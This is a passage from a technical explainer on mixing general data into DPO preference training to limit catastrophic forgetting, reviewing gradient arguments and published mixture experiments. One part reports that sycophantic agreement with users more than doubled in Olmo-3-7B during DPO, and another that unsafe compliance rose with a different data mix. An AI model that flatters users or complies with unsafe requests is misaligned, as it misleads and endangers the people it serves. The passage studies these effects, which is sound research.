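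Mixing in general data also slows learning on the specialised data. By the same calculation, if ‖s‖² is also 1, the specialised loss falls by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75 (times η), compared with 1 when training on specialised data alone. Most of the slowdown comes from the smaller share of specialised data, and the rest from the conflict. At an equal mix, the specialised loss falls by only 0.375.

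The threshold depends on the lengths of the gradients, so the 20% in this example is not a rule of thumb. If the specialised gradient is twice as long, s·g is −0.5 and the threshold rises to one third. If the model already does well on the general data, g may be very short. If g is a tenth as long as in the example and s is unchanged, the threshold is 71%. Each step then does little damage, however, and g usually grows as the general loss rises. In practice, general skills may decline slightly at first, and the mixture may counteract the decline more strongly as it grows.

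Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, derive a related condition for a model that learns one set of facts and then trains on something else. The data they mix in contain none of the facts that the model is supposed to keep. This is a common situation, since general data rarely match the skills at risk exactly. If q is the gradient of the loss on the skill that needs protection, the condition becomes

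$$(1-w)\,s\cdot q+w\,g\cdot q\ge 0$$

If s·q is −0.25 and g·q is 0.5, the threshold is one third. If s·q is negative and g·q is zero or negative, no mixture can meet the condition. The wrong kind of general data can therefore fail in any amount. When Chen and colleagues taught a model a second set of facts, mixing in random words made it forget more of the first set, whereas mixing in text from a knowledge-rich corpus helped it remember.

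This analysis describes a single small training step. Both gradients change during training, so a share that is large enough at the start may be too small later. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step points in a somewhat different direction. Chen and colleagues present their condition as an aid to intuition and treat a whole stage of training as one step. Their first stage ran until its loss was close to zero, where the gradient is usually close to zero too, so a first-order calculation probably explains little of the forgetting that followed.

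A lower loss on general data also does not guarantee that the model has kept a skill, because likelihood displacement can affect general preference pairs too. The condition explains why mixing could work and why no single ratio will suit every dataset, but a team still has to find its ratio by experiment.

### Preference pairs, demonstrations and KL penalties

General material can take several forms, and they do not affect the model in the same way.

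| General material | What training rewards | Average gradient at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs with the DPO loss | A wider gap between chosen and rejected responses | Usually not zero |
| Other people's or models' answers with the SFT loss | A higher probability for those answers | Usually not zero |
| General prompts with a KL penalty | The same probabilities as the reference model | Zero |
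| The starting model's own answers with the SFT loss | The same probabilities as the starting model | Zero |

General preference pairs are the easiest to add, because they need no change to the training code. But they do not simply hold the model in place. Before the first update every margin is zero, so every pair, general or specialised, has the gradient

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(g^+-g^-)$$

where g⁺ and g⁻ are again the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. General pairs therefore start to change the model at once, towards whatever separates their chosen responses from their rejected ones. If the chosen answers are longer, the model may learn to write longer answers, even if the team added the pairs only to protect its coding.

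*Style-Debiased DPO* takes its general pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the same kind of data that weakened Qwen's coding in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Projects differ in which preference datasets they count as general, and a dataset counted as general can still weaken a model's other skills.

A preference pair can be neutral at the start if its label is random. *Style-Debiased DPO* describes an earlier method called tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses and picks the "chosen" one by chance. The average loss over the two possible labels is

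$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\beta m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

This loss is lowest when the margin m is zero, so on average such pairs don't push the model at first, and later they counteract any growth in the margin. Tie training is meant to stop DPO from learning irrelevant features such as length, and whether it helps protect skills is an open question. It restrains only the gap between two responses, so both could still become less likely.

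Demonstrations are prompts with one good answer each, and the SFT loss on them is −log π(y|x). This loss rises whenever the answer becomes less probable, so it guards against displacement, which the DPO loss does not. For mathematics or code, a team can check each answer before using it. However, demonstrations by other authors pull the model towards their wording and format as well as their content.

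A KL penalty needs only prompts. For each general prompt, it measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{general prompts}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. When the trained model and the reference model are identical, the divergence between them is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The penalty therefore teaches the model no new preference, and it affects training only after the model has moved away from the reference model.

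Suppose the specialised data push the model in one direction with constant force a, and the penalty at distance δ from the start is ½λkδ², where k describes how sharply the divergence rises. The penalty's opposing force is λkδ, so the two balance at δ = a/(λk), and doubling λ halves the drift. The penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes, and it limits drift only on the prompts where the team computes it.

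The table's last row is closely related to the KL penalty. As shown earlier, the average SFT loss on the reference model's own answers equals the KL divergence plus a constant. The two losses therefore have the same average gradient, so a team can get the effect of the penalty by saving the reference model's answers beforehand and training on them as ordinary demonstrations. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses this method in reinforcement learning, with one answer from the initial model for every four samples from the model in training, and gives the loss on the initial model's answers a weight of 0.1.

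### What a ratio counts

A "50:50" mixture can mean different things depending on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. If a training set has equal numbers of specialised and general examples, but the specialised responses have 800 tokens each and the general ones 200, the mixture is 50:50 by example and 80:20 by token. An equal split by token would need four general examples for each specialised one.

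For DPO, the number of tokens is often a better guide than the number of examples to how much each kind of data influences training, because the loss sums log-probabilities over whole responses and longer responses tend to produce larger gradients. However, if two long responses in a pair are nearly identical, much of their effect cancels.

When a team combines DPO pairs with demonstrations, the scale of each loss can matter more than the number of pairs or demonstrations. With a beta of 0.1, DPO initially multiplies each token's gradient by 0.05. An SFT loss multiplies it by 1 if it sums over tokens, or by 0.005 if it averages over a 200-token answer. This one software setting therefore determines whether a token in a demonstration counts for twenty times as much as a token in a preference pair, or a tenth as much. A team should record the number of examples, the number of response tokens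 and the weight of each loss.

Published ratios need the same care. *Style-Debiased DPO* describes half of its training data as general and lists a replay ratio of 0.5, but its experiment on questions about stories used 52,582 specialised pairs and 43,835 general ones, a general share of 45%. Its experiment on updating facts used 387,287 specialised pairs and again 43,835 general ones, a general share of 10%. The numbers of training steps match these totals. The specialised pairs in the second experiment averaged about 38 tokens, including the prompt and both responses, so the general share by token was probably much higher than 10%.

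Sometimes the ratio is a percentage of the old dataset rather than of the new mixture. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) defines the rehearsal ratio as the percentage of each earlier dataset that is reused in the current stage. If three earlier datasets have 10,000 examples each and the new one has 2,000, a rehearsal ratio of 10% adds 3,000 old examples, which make up 60% of the training set.

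A team can also set the ratio within each batch, the group of examples used for one update. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) tested batch ratios as uneven as 15 mathematics examples to one general example, or 6.2% general data. At that ratio, a batch of 32 has two general examples. If the software instead draws examples at random from the whole mixture, about 13% of such batches will contain no general examples, so a team that wants a small general share should fix the number of general examples in each batch.

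### Adding general data or replacing specialised data

Suppose a team has 3,200 specialised pairs and trains for one pass with 32 pairs in each update. It could make an equal mixture of specialised and general data by adding general pairs or by replacing some of the specialised pairs with general ones.

| Plan | Specialised pairs | General pairs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised data only | 3,200 | 0 | 100 |
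| Add general data | 3,200 | 3,200 | 200 |
| Replace half of the data | 1,600 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Control for replacement | 1,600 | 0 | 50 |

When the team adds general data, each update contains half as many specialised pairs, but there are twice as many updates. The specialised data therefore has about the same total effect on the model, but training takes twice as long. When the team instead replaces half of the specialised data with general data, training takes no longer, but the specialised data has half the effect.

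This makes a good result from replacement hard to interpret. The general pairs may have protected the model's general skills, or the model may have forgotten less because it trained on fewer specialised pairs, as with Kim and colleagues' random subsets. The control run in the last row helps distinguish these explanations.

Published experiments use both designs. Chen and colleagues add two mixing examples for every original example, which triples the amount of training. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total number of tokens and divides them between datasets, so a larger share for one leaves fewer tokens for the others. The same percentage of mixing data therefore adds training in the first design but replaces other data in the second.

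A team also has to decide how to divide the general share among skills. A sampling weight is the probability that the next example comes from a particular dataset. If sampling is proportional to size and 500 of 50,000 general pairs are in French, 10,000 draws will include only about 100 French pairs. Raising the French weight to 10% gives about 1,000 draws, so each French pair appears twice on average. Thede and colleagues used a scaling factor for each dataset to keep about 75,000 general pairs from overwhelming the legal or medical preferences.

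Repeating examples has diminishing returns in DPO, because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the model learns it. If the general pairs have fallen to a weight of 0.14 while the specialised ones are still at 0.5, the general data gets only 22% of the total weight in an equal mixture. The model may also memorise the repeated answers without keeping the broader skill, so it is usually better to find more examples than to repeat the same few.

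### Choosing a ratio by trial

Before searching for a ratio, a team should list the skills at risk, matching the list to its retention tests, and make sure the general data cover each one. Thede and colleagues built their general preference data from chat, reasoning and coding, and their description mentions no multilingual data. It is unclear whether this explains the fall in their models' multilingual scores, but a team that needs French should not expect English chat data to preserve a model's French.

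For each skill, the team collects or generates prompts and answers. It should check the answers where it can, for example by running code against test cases, and keep the required output formats. Varying the style of the answers may not be enough. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, found that mixing two answer styles protected old skills far less than using answers generated by a model, which were closer to what the original model would have written.

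Before training, the team must remove from the training set anything that also appears in its tests. Otherwise the model could learn the answers to the retention questions and keep its score even if the skill had declined. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, 3.48% of the questions in the test on updated facts matched a training question word for word. Removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.001, but a team can't know the effect in advance. A search for exact copies will miss reworded or translated questions, so the team should also look for long shared phrases and read the closest matches.

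The team then runs small trials at several ratios, with the same specialised pairs in each. Suppose the company from the earlier example still wants a 60% win rate and no drop of more than one point in any skill. This table uses invented results to illustrate the choice.

| Specialised pairs | General pairs | General share | Win rate | Largest loss in any skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 66% | 3.0 points |
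| 2,000 | 500 | 20% | 65% | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 62% | 0.6 points |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 75% | 57% | 0.3 points |

Only the mixture with 50% general data meets both requirements. The company could next try shares between 20% and 50% to recover some of the win rate. If no mixture had met both requirements, the company would have needed different data or a training method that changes the model less, and it should not have relaxed the requirements after seeing the results.

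A small trial can rule out bad ratios, but it cannot show that the loss of general skills is below one point unless the tests have thousands of questions. A ratio that works in the trial may also fail in a longer run, because the gradients change and losses can accumulate. The team should repeat the best one or two ratios with different seeds, then test the full-length run as thoroughly as any finished model.

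With many datasets, trying every combination takes too much compute. Hu and colleagues reduce the compute needed with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. They train one adapter on the old mixture and one on each new dataset. A weighted average of the adapters approximates a model trained on a mixture, so 30% of the old adapter and 70% of a new one approximates training on a 30:70 mixture. They measure the losses for many such averages without further training, fit a curve to the results, and train the full model on the mixture predicted to be best. The predictions closely followed the results of real training runs. The experiments covered pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a form of distillation, but not DPO, so a team using the method for DPO should check a few predictions with real runs.

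Hu and colleagues choose the mixture that minimises a weighted sum of losses, which can allow a large decline in one skill in exchange for small gains in several others. Setting a limit for each skill prevents this. The difference could matter for Thomson, a model that Thomson Reuters built from Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report setting the data proportions after pretraining with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which mixture to try next. Thomson's overall average was 78.5, up from Qwen's 73.0, but its coding score was 39.9, down from 43.9. Several stages of training contributed to these changes, so the scores do not measure the effect of the mixture alone.

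### When the original training data is unavailable

The most direct form of replay reuses the examples that taught the model the skill. *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this experience replay and distinguishes it from generative replay, in which a model writes the replay data. Teams that adapt an open model usually lack the original data, so they have to find a substitute or generate one.

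Public instruction and preference datasets are the simplest substitute for a model's original fine-tuning data, but they may differ from what the developer used. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) instead reconstructs a general dataset to replace the original. In its experiments, the training mixture was 83% reconstructed data and 17% medical data.

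Self-generated replay needs only general prompts, which a team can often take from a public dataset even if it does not trust the answers there. The frozen starting model answers the prompts before preference training begins, and the team adds these answers to the training mixture with the SFT loss. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* does this with about 2,500 prompts per training round from the public SmolTalk collection. The researchers exclude prompts that overlap with the evaluation data or resemble the new task. The retention losses use the original model as their reference in every round. If each round used the previous round's model instead, small changes could add up without any single round appearing to drift far.

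A team without suitable prompts can generate those too. In Self-Synthesized Rehearsal, a method from a 2024 paper, a base model sees a few worked examples and writes new prompts and answers. The latest version of the model, which has learned the earlier tasks, rewrites the answers, and the researchers keep a diverse selection of good ones. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) samples text from a model given only the marker that opens a document. Its experiments suggest that whether such text helps depends on how well the model that wrote it matches the model that trains on it. This favours text from the starting model, but unprompted text may contain few examples of a rare skill.

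The sampling method also matters. The average gradient is zero at the start only if the answers follow the model's own probabilities, which means sampling at a temperature of 1 and keeping every answer. Suppose the model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, it would pick the first about 84% of the time, and training on those samples would push that token's probability towards 84%. The replay data would then make the model more confident, a side effect that DPO can also have.

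Filtering replay data also changes the model's behaviour rather than only preserving it, but is often worthwhile. For example, removing wrong answers to mathematics problems teaches the model to be right more often. A team can also pair each wrong answer with a correct answer to the same problem and use the pairs as preference data. Open-ended writing has no simple check for correctness, so keeping an unfiltered sample is the safer way to preserve existing behaviour.

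Even an unfiltered sample of the starting model's answers is neutral only on average. With one saved answer per prompt and many passes through the data, the model will start to favour those answers over others it used to give. Using several answers per prompt, or fewer passes, reduces this effect. The team should also keep some of the starting model's answers out of training and use them to check for drift. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* uses 170 separate examples for this check and measures the divergence on them every ten updates. Low divergence is evidence against drift only for the kinds of prompt in the held-out sample, so that sample should cover every skill on the team's list.

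## What experiments on data mixtures have found

Experiments clearly show that the choice of data in a preference mixture can determine whether a model's general skills improve or decline. They provide less evidence about the best ratio of specialised to general data, because the experiments with the clearest results changed the source, quality or amount of data as well as the ratio.

### Amount and proportion

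Researchers first studied data proportions in supervised fine-tuning. For *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2024), Dong, Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and general conversations. Scores in mathematics and code kept rising with more data, while general ability levelled off after about 1,000 examples. Mixing the three kinds of data helped when there was little of each, but the skills interfered with one another when there was a lot. The amount of data affected the scores more than the proportions did.

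Teaching the skills one after another made the models forget earlier ones. To counter this, the researchers trained the model first on mathematics and code, and then on general conversations mixed with a small sample of the mathematics and code. This is a form of replay, but it protects specialised skills learned earlier rather than general ones, as replay usually does.

These findings may not carry over to DPO. The LLaMA models had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the study mostly measured how they acquired skills, whereas DPO usually starts from a model that already has them. More preference data can also lead to more forgetting. Kim and colleagues found more forgetting with the full dataset than with a random 5% of the pairs.

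Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested preference mixtures while building Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding pairs with new prompts raised the average score more than adding pairs for prompts already in the mixture. Synthetic pairs aimed at a single skill improved that skill for precise instruction following, but not for mathematics or code.

### Training on code alone

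In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets. TuluDPO (the preference mixture from Tülu 3) and ORPO cover many tasks, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer concentrate on helpful answers, and the fifth dataset contains only code. The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both given the same supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3's instruction data, and kept the DPO settings the same for every dataset.

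The table shows how many points each score changed during DPO. UltraMix is a mixture that the researchers selected from all five datasets.

| Benchmark | Llama: code only | TuluDPO | UltraMix | Qwen: code only | TuluDPO | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | +12.75 | +9.31 | +11.12 | +11.88 | +7.83 | +9.61 |
| HumanEval+ (code, stricter tests) | +7.32 | +3.07 | +4.79 | +9.64 | +5.98 | +7.20 |
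| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −9.90 | +2.98 | +3.75 | +0.34 | +1.10 | +3.21 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | −7.03 | +4.44 | +4.41 | +0.37 | +1.85 | +3.04 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | −6.47 | −1.10 | +0.66 | −2.69 | −0.21 | +1.47 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −2.55 | +7.90 | +8.68 | +2.99 | +9.98 | +11.82 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −2.34 | +1.17 | +2.31 | +0.41 | +0.69 | +1.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.16 | +3.29 | +6.29 | +0.97 | +5.57 | +11.43 |
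| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +9.31 | +9.94 | +16.48 | +0.46 | +2.82 | +6.36 |
| Mean of all 14 benchmarks | +0.07 | +3.87 | +5.95 | +1.56 | +3.01 | +5.50 |

The code-only dataset produced the largest coding gains on both models, but Llama lost almost 10 points on school science and between six and seven on common sense. These losses don't show in its overall average because gains in coding and on TruthfulQA offset them. Without the two coding tests, the average fell by 1.6 points.

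Qwen trained on the same pairs with the same settings, and its average on the 12 non-coding tests did not change. Its largest loss was 2.69 points, on WinoGrande. Specialised data alone can therefore damage one model and barely harm another. The two models share their supervised fine-tuning data, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves, but the experiment does not show which property matters. The researchers also trained six other models on the code-only dataset. The overall average, which includes the coding gains, rose for four and fell for two, SmolLM3-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

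Likelihood displacement could explain part of Llama's loss. In some of the code-only pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on similar pairs like these lowered the probability of the chosen responses. Djuhera and colleagues did not track these probabilities, and the explanation would also have to account for Qwen's results.

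TuluDPO did much less harm and still improved coding. About 12% of its prompts concern code, yet training on it produced 42% to 73% of the code-only dataset's gains, depending on the model and test. This comparison does not isolate the effect of adding general data to a fixed set of code pairs, because the datasets also differ in size, in the models that wrote the responses, and in the quality of their code pairs.

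### Building a better mixture

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to label each prompt's task, difficulty and quality, and a reward model to score both responses in each pair. In the four datasets that cover more than code, the reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in 20% to 30% of pairs. They removed these pairs, along with low-quality prompts, very easy prompts, duplicates and pairs whose chosen response scored low for its dataset. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO.

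The filtered mixture had a slightly higher overall average than TuluDPO but was worse on the skills TuluDPO had improved most clearly. Instruction following was about one point lower on both models, and HumanEval was 1.6 points lower on Llama and 2.4 points lower on Qwen. The researchers suspected that the filter had removed too many useful examples of these skills. They added 17,000 pairs for mathematics and code, and then 3,000 for information seeking and reasoning, accepting prompts of average quality for the last group.

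The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, of which 81% come from TuluDPO and 7% from the code-only dataset. Both models scored higher than before training on all 14 benchmarks, and they beat the versions trained on TuluDPO on coding, mathematics and instruction following. This is good evidence that a model can gain a specialised skill through DPO without losing the general skills these benchmarks measure.

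Some of the improvement may be specific to those benchmarks, because the researchers decided what to add after seeing results on them. UltraMix also had the highest average of all the datasets on each of the six other models, so the improvement does not depend on Llama or Qwen. However, the researchers tested all eight models on the same benchmarks, so these results don't show whether the improvement extends to other benchmarks.

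The last addition enlarged the dataset by only 1.6%, and the average rose by 0.68 points on Llama and 0.43 on Qwen. These gains cannot be credited to the 3,000 new pairs alone, because the published shares of each source imply that this step also added about 12,000 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback. The two datasets overlap, so deduplication may have kept different copies each time.

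Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics examples may matter more than their share, since TuluDPO did better on mathematics than ORPO even though it is 17% mathematics and ORPO is 29%. TuluDPO did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, but ORPO did better on GSM8K with both models. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on both tests with fewer mathematics pairs, about 36,000 against roughly 45,000. Neither the number nor the share explains all these results, so the quality of the pairs probably matters as well.

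A test on another dataset, HelpSteer3, shows that the choice of filter also matters. Keeping only pairs where the reward model agreed with the label raised the average by 0.72 points on Llama and 0.37 on Qwen. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in reward lowered it by 1.08 and 0.67 points. A large difference doesn't help when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and filtering for large differences can also leave too few examples of some tasks.

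### Changing who wrote the responses

A mixture can also change even when its tasks stay the same. Developers of open models have recently used delta learning, which relies more on the difference in quality between two responses than on the quality of either. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes taking responses that were no longer useful for training on their own and pairing them with even worse ones. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the difference in quality. Both may be true if the chosen responses are already good, since Pan and colleagues saw the largest effects when they replaced poor ones.

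The simplest version of delta learning takes every chosen response from one larger model and every rejected response from one smaller model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares such single-source datasets with the preference mixture for Olmo 2, an earlier model in the same series. The table gives the changes in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's scores, in points. The single-source column is an average over five pairs of models.

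| Benchmark | Starting score | Olmo 2 mixture | Single-source datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 40.17 | +9.23 | +2.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.40 | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.48 | +2.68 | +0.94 |
| MATH-500 | 22.80 | 0.00 | +0.48 |
| GSM8K | 53.37 | +3.64 | −0.03 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.75 | +4.28 | +0.62 |
| HumanEval | 46.34 | +1.22 | −0.49 |
| Mean | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.55 |

The mixture lowered no score for the model or for Gemma-2-2B, whose average rose by 3.83 points. The single-source datasets did little harm, but the model also learned little from them. Their largest loss on any test was 1.22 points on HumanEval, or two problems. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a dataset protects skills, unless the model also learned something from it.

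These benchmarks can also miss changes in a model's default behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often a model goes along with a user when it should not. The rate more than doubled in Olmo-3-7B during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

The study reports that Olmo 3's preference data contained 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. For the delta-learning pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Training on the delta-learning part alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged part alone. The two parts are the same size, so the number of pairs cannot explain the difference. However, the parts may differ in both their prompts and the models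 that wrote the responses, so a team that wanted to reduce this behaviour would still have to find out which of these caused it.

### Adding general pairs for protection

UltraMix and the Olmo mixtures are designed to improve many skills at once. A team with a specialised goal needs to know whether including general preference pairs protects the model's other skills. Two studies are relevant to this question, and their results seem at first to disagree.

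*Style-Debiased DPO* reports almost no loss of general skills in its preference stage. The method teaches a model the content of stories, or facts that change over time. It first continues pretraining on synthetic documents, then applies a variant of DPO that reverses some preference labels so that the model learns facts instead of style. The preference stage also trains the model on general pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using ordinary DPO.

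The table gives the general share, measured by number of pairs, and the average score on six general benchmarks before and after the preference stage. Target gain is the change in accuracy on questions about the new material.

| Model and task | General pairs | Target gain | General average | Change | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, stories | 45% | +1.8 | 59.5 to 58.7 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
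| Llama-3.1-8B, changing facts | 10% | +9.7 | 61.0 to 59.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, changing facts | about 10% | +4.6 | 67.3 to 67.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma4-E2B, changing facts | about 10% | +23.2 | 53.6 to 51.5 | −2.1 | −4.6 |

The study describes the losses as within a measurement error of 0.5. If that figure is in percentage points, three of the four changes are larger than the error, so the losses are small but not negligible. Much of the loss is in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B fell 4.4 points on GSM8K, while its average score, which includes GSM8K, fell 1.3 points.

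The smaller loss at 45% also does not show that more general data gives better protection, because the experiments on stories and on changing facts used different Llama versions, learning rates and numbers of updates. Results for Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions even though both models trained with about 10% general pairs.

Much bigger losses occurred before DPO began. Continued pretraining lowered the general average by 6.3 points in the story experiment and 7.2 points in the Llama experiment on changing facts. In the story experiment, GSM8K fell from 75.6 to 53.1 during continued pretraining and by only another two points during DPO. A team that saw only the final scores might blame DPO for losses that came from continued pretraining.

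In the story experiment, the amount of learning also seemed to matter even when the general data stayed the same. Most of the full-length runs lost between 1.36 and 1.63 points on a separate measurement of the general average, whatever their loss function or learning rate. One run lost only 0.21 points, but its accuracy on the stories had also barely changed. The study concludes that the loss of general skills follows how far the model moves, not how many tokens it is trained on. None of the experiments removed the general pairs, so they don't show how much those pairs limited that movement.

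Thede and colleagues removed the general preference pairs, which made up about 75,000 of the 126,000 pairs in their usual legal mixture. They tested data mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the two in sequence.

In one test, researchers replaced the whole legal mixture with an equally large sample of general data from Tülu 3. The effect on forgetting varied by skill. If the legal material were the main cause, forgetting should have decreased for every skill.

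| Skill or behaviour | Forgetting with Tülu 3 data instead of the legal mixture |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | Slightly more |
| Coping with reworded questions | Less |
| Refusing unsafe requests | More |
| Leaving out unnecessary points | More |
| Covering the important points | Less |
| Following instructions | Slightly more |
| Keeping to an output format | Less |

At least half of the legal mixture was general data, so the test did not compare purely legal data with purely general data. The general data also came from a different collection in each condition, so an effect could come from the missing legal examples or from differences between the two general collections.

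The other test removed the general data and trained on legal data alone, which is a more relevant comparison for a team deciding whether to use replay. Including general data reduced forgetting for some combinations of model and skill but increased it for others, most often in default behaviour and in how reliably the models followed instructions and formats. Thede and colleagues conclude that adding general data does not reliably prevent forgetting.

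Even this test does not isolate the ratio. The researchers say they held the overall training budget fixed, but they removed 75,000 of the 126,000 pairs. If they repeated the legal pairs to make up the difference, each pair had about two and a half times its previous influence. If they did not, the models trained for less time. These two designs could lead to opposite conclusions about replay, and it is unclear from the description which one they used.

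Their summary also averages the results of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the controlled comparison, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly five times as much forgetting as DPO, so its results may dominate the average, and the summary may not hold for DPO alone.

### Why the two studies may not conflict

The average losses in the two studies are similar when expressed as relative changes. CapTrack's average for DPO was −2.4%. The Llama models in *Style-Debiased DPO* fell by 0.8 and 1.3 points, or about −1.3% and −2.1% in relative terms. The comparison is rough because CapTrack averages the relative changes of many different measures, but it suggests that the studies differ more in what they measured than in how much the models forgot.

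A small average loss also leaves little for general pairs to prevent. If a model would lose only two points without general data, adding that data could save at most two points, which would be hard to detect with a small test or a single training run. Both studies made one pass through the data at low learning rates, between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. CapTrack's settings also appear to include a retention term, which could have reduced the losses further. General data could matter much more with a higher learning rate or longer training. The code-only results for Llama show that DPO can cause losses several times larger.

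The tests covered different skills too. *Style-Debiased DPO* used MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, all in English. CapTrack found its largest losses from DPO in multilingual questions, refusals of unsafe requests and the use of software tools. A model in the *Style-Debiased DPO* experiments could have had the same losses without any change in its six scores.

General data may also fail to cover the skill at risk of being lost. The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF consists mostly of everyday requests, and mathematics scores fell more than the general average did in three of the four experiments that used it. CapTrack's general pairs seem to include no multilingual data, and Tülu 3's preference data (TuluDPO) would fill only part of that gap. Djuhera and colleagues found that about 12% of it is not in English, and most of that is French and German.

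A model also learns the preferences expressed in general pairs. If the chosen responses in a chat dataset are more compliant than the rejected ones, adding the dataset may preserve a model's helpfulness but make it refuse fewer requests. This could explain why unsafe compliance increased when Tülu 3 data replaced the legal mixture, though Thede and colleagues did not trace the change to particular pairs.

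The work on UltraMix offers some indirect support for matching general data to the skills at risk. Scores on coding and instruction following rose after the researchers added pairs for particular tasks, but they were comparing mixtures and did not measure how well the added data protects skills during training on a specialised dataset.

### Which experiments varied the ratio

The table sets out what each experiment changed. Where a row gives two numbers, they follow the order of the models.

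| Experiment | Models | What changed | Result for the target | Result for other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | LLaMA, 7 to 33 billion parameters | Amount and ratio of mathematics, code and conversation | Amount mattered more than ratio | Skills competed when data were plentiful |
| Djuhera and colleagues, code only | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Whole dataset, including its size | HumanEval +12.8, +11.9 | Average of 12 tests −1.6, 0.0 |
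| Djuhera and colleagues, UltraMix | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Sources, quality, size and tasks | HumanEval +11.1, +9.6 | Average of 12 tests +5.6, +5.0 |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Qwen2-1.5B | Broad mixture or single-source pairs | IFEval +9.2 or +2.3 | Average of six tests +2.2 or +0.3 |
| *Style-Debiased DPO* | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Task, model, settings and general share (45%, 10%) | +1.8, +9.7 | Average of six tests −0.8, −1.3 |
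| Thede and colleagues, Tülu 3 data | Llama, Gemma and Qwen, 8 to 14 billion parameters | General share and general source | No legal score for this test | Better or worse, depending on the skill |
| Thede and colleagues, general data removed | The same three models | General share, and either repetition or training time | No legal score for this test | Better or worse, depending on the skill |
| Li and Khashabi | Tulu-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Share of on-policy pairs only | Equal shares did best | No meaningful fall in the average |

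None of these DPO experiments varies only the share of general data. Li and Khashabi came closest to a controlled comparison of ratios by keeping the loss and the number of pairs the same. But their ratio concerns who wrote the responses, so their equal split isn't evidence that half of a mixture should be general data.

A direct test would resemble the trials described earlier, using the same specialised pairs with different shares of general data and measuring performance on the target task each time. The legal tests did not include that measurement, so a mixture that reduced forgetting may have done so only because the model learned less law.

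In supervised fine-tuning, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* directly varied the share of general examples while teaching a small model mathematics. It found that even 6.2% was enough to prevent a collapse in an older skill, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The general examples and the retention test both came from that task, which is the easiest case for replay. The result is weak evidence about how much English chat data a model would need to keep its ability in French.

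## Choosing the loss function and the strength of training

Once a team has its data mixture, it should first consider how hard to train on it, and then which loss to use. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, but Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that researchers took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made the method work.

### Beta, learning rate and number of updates

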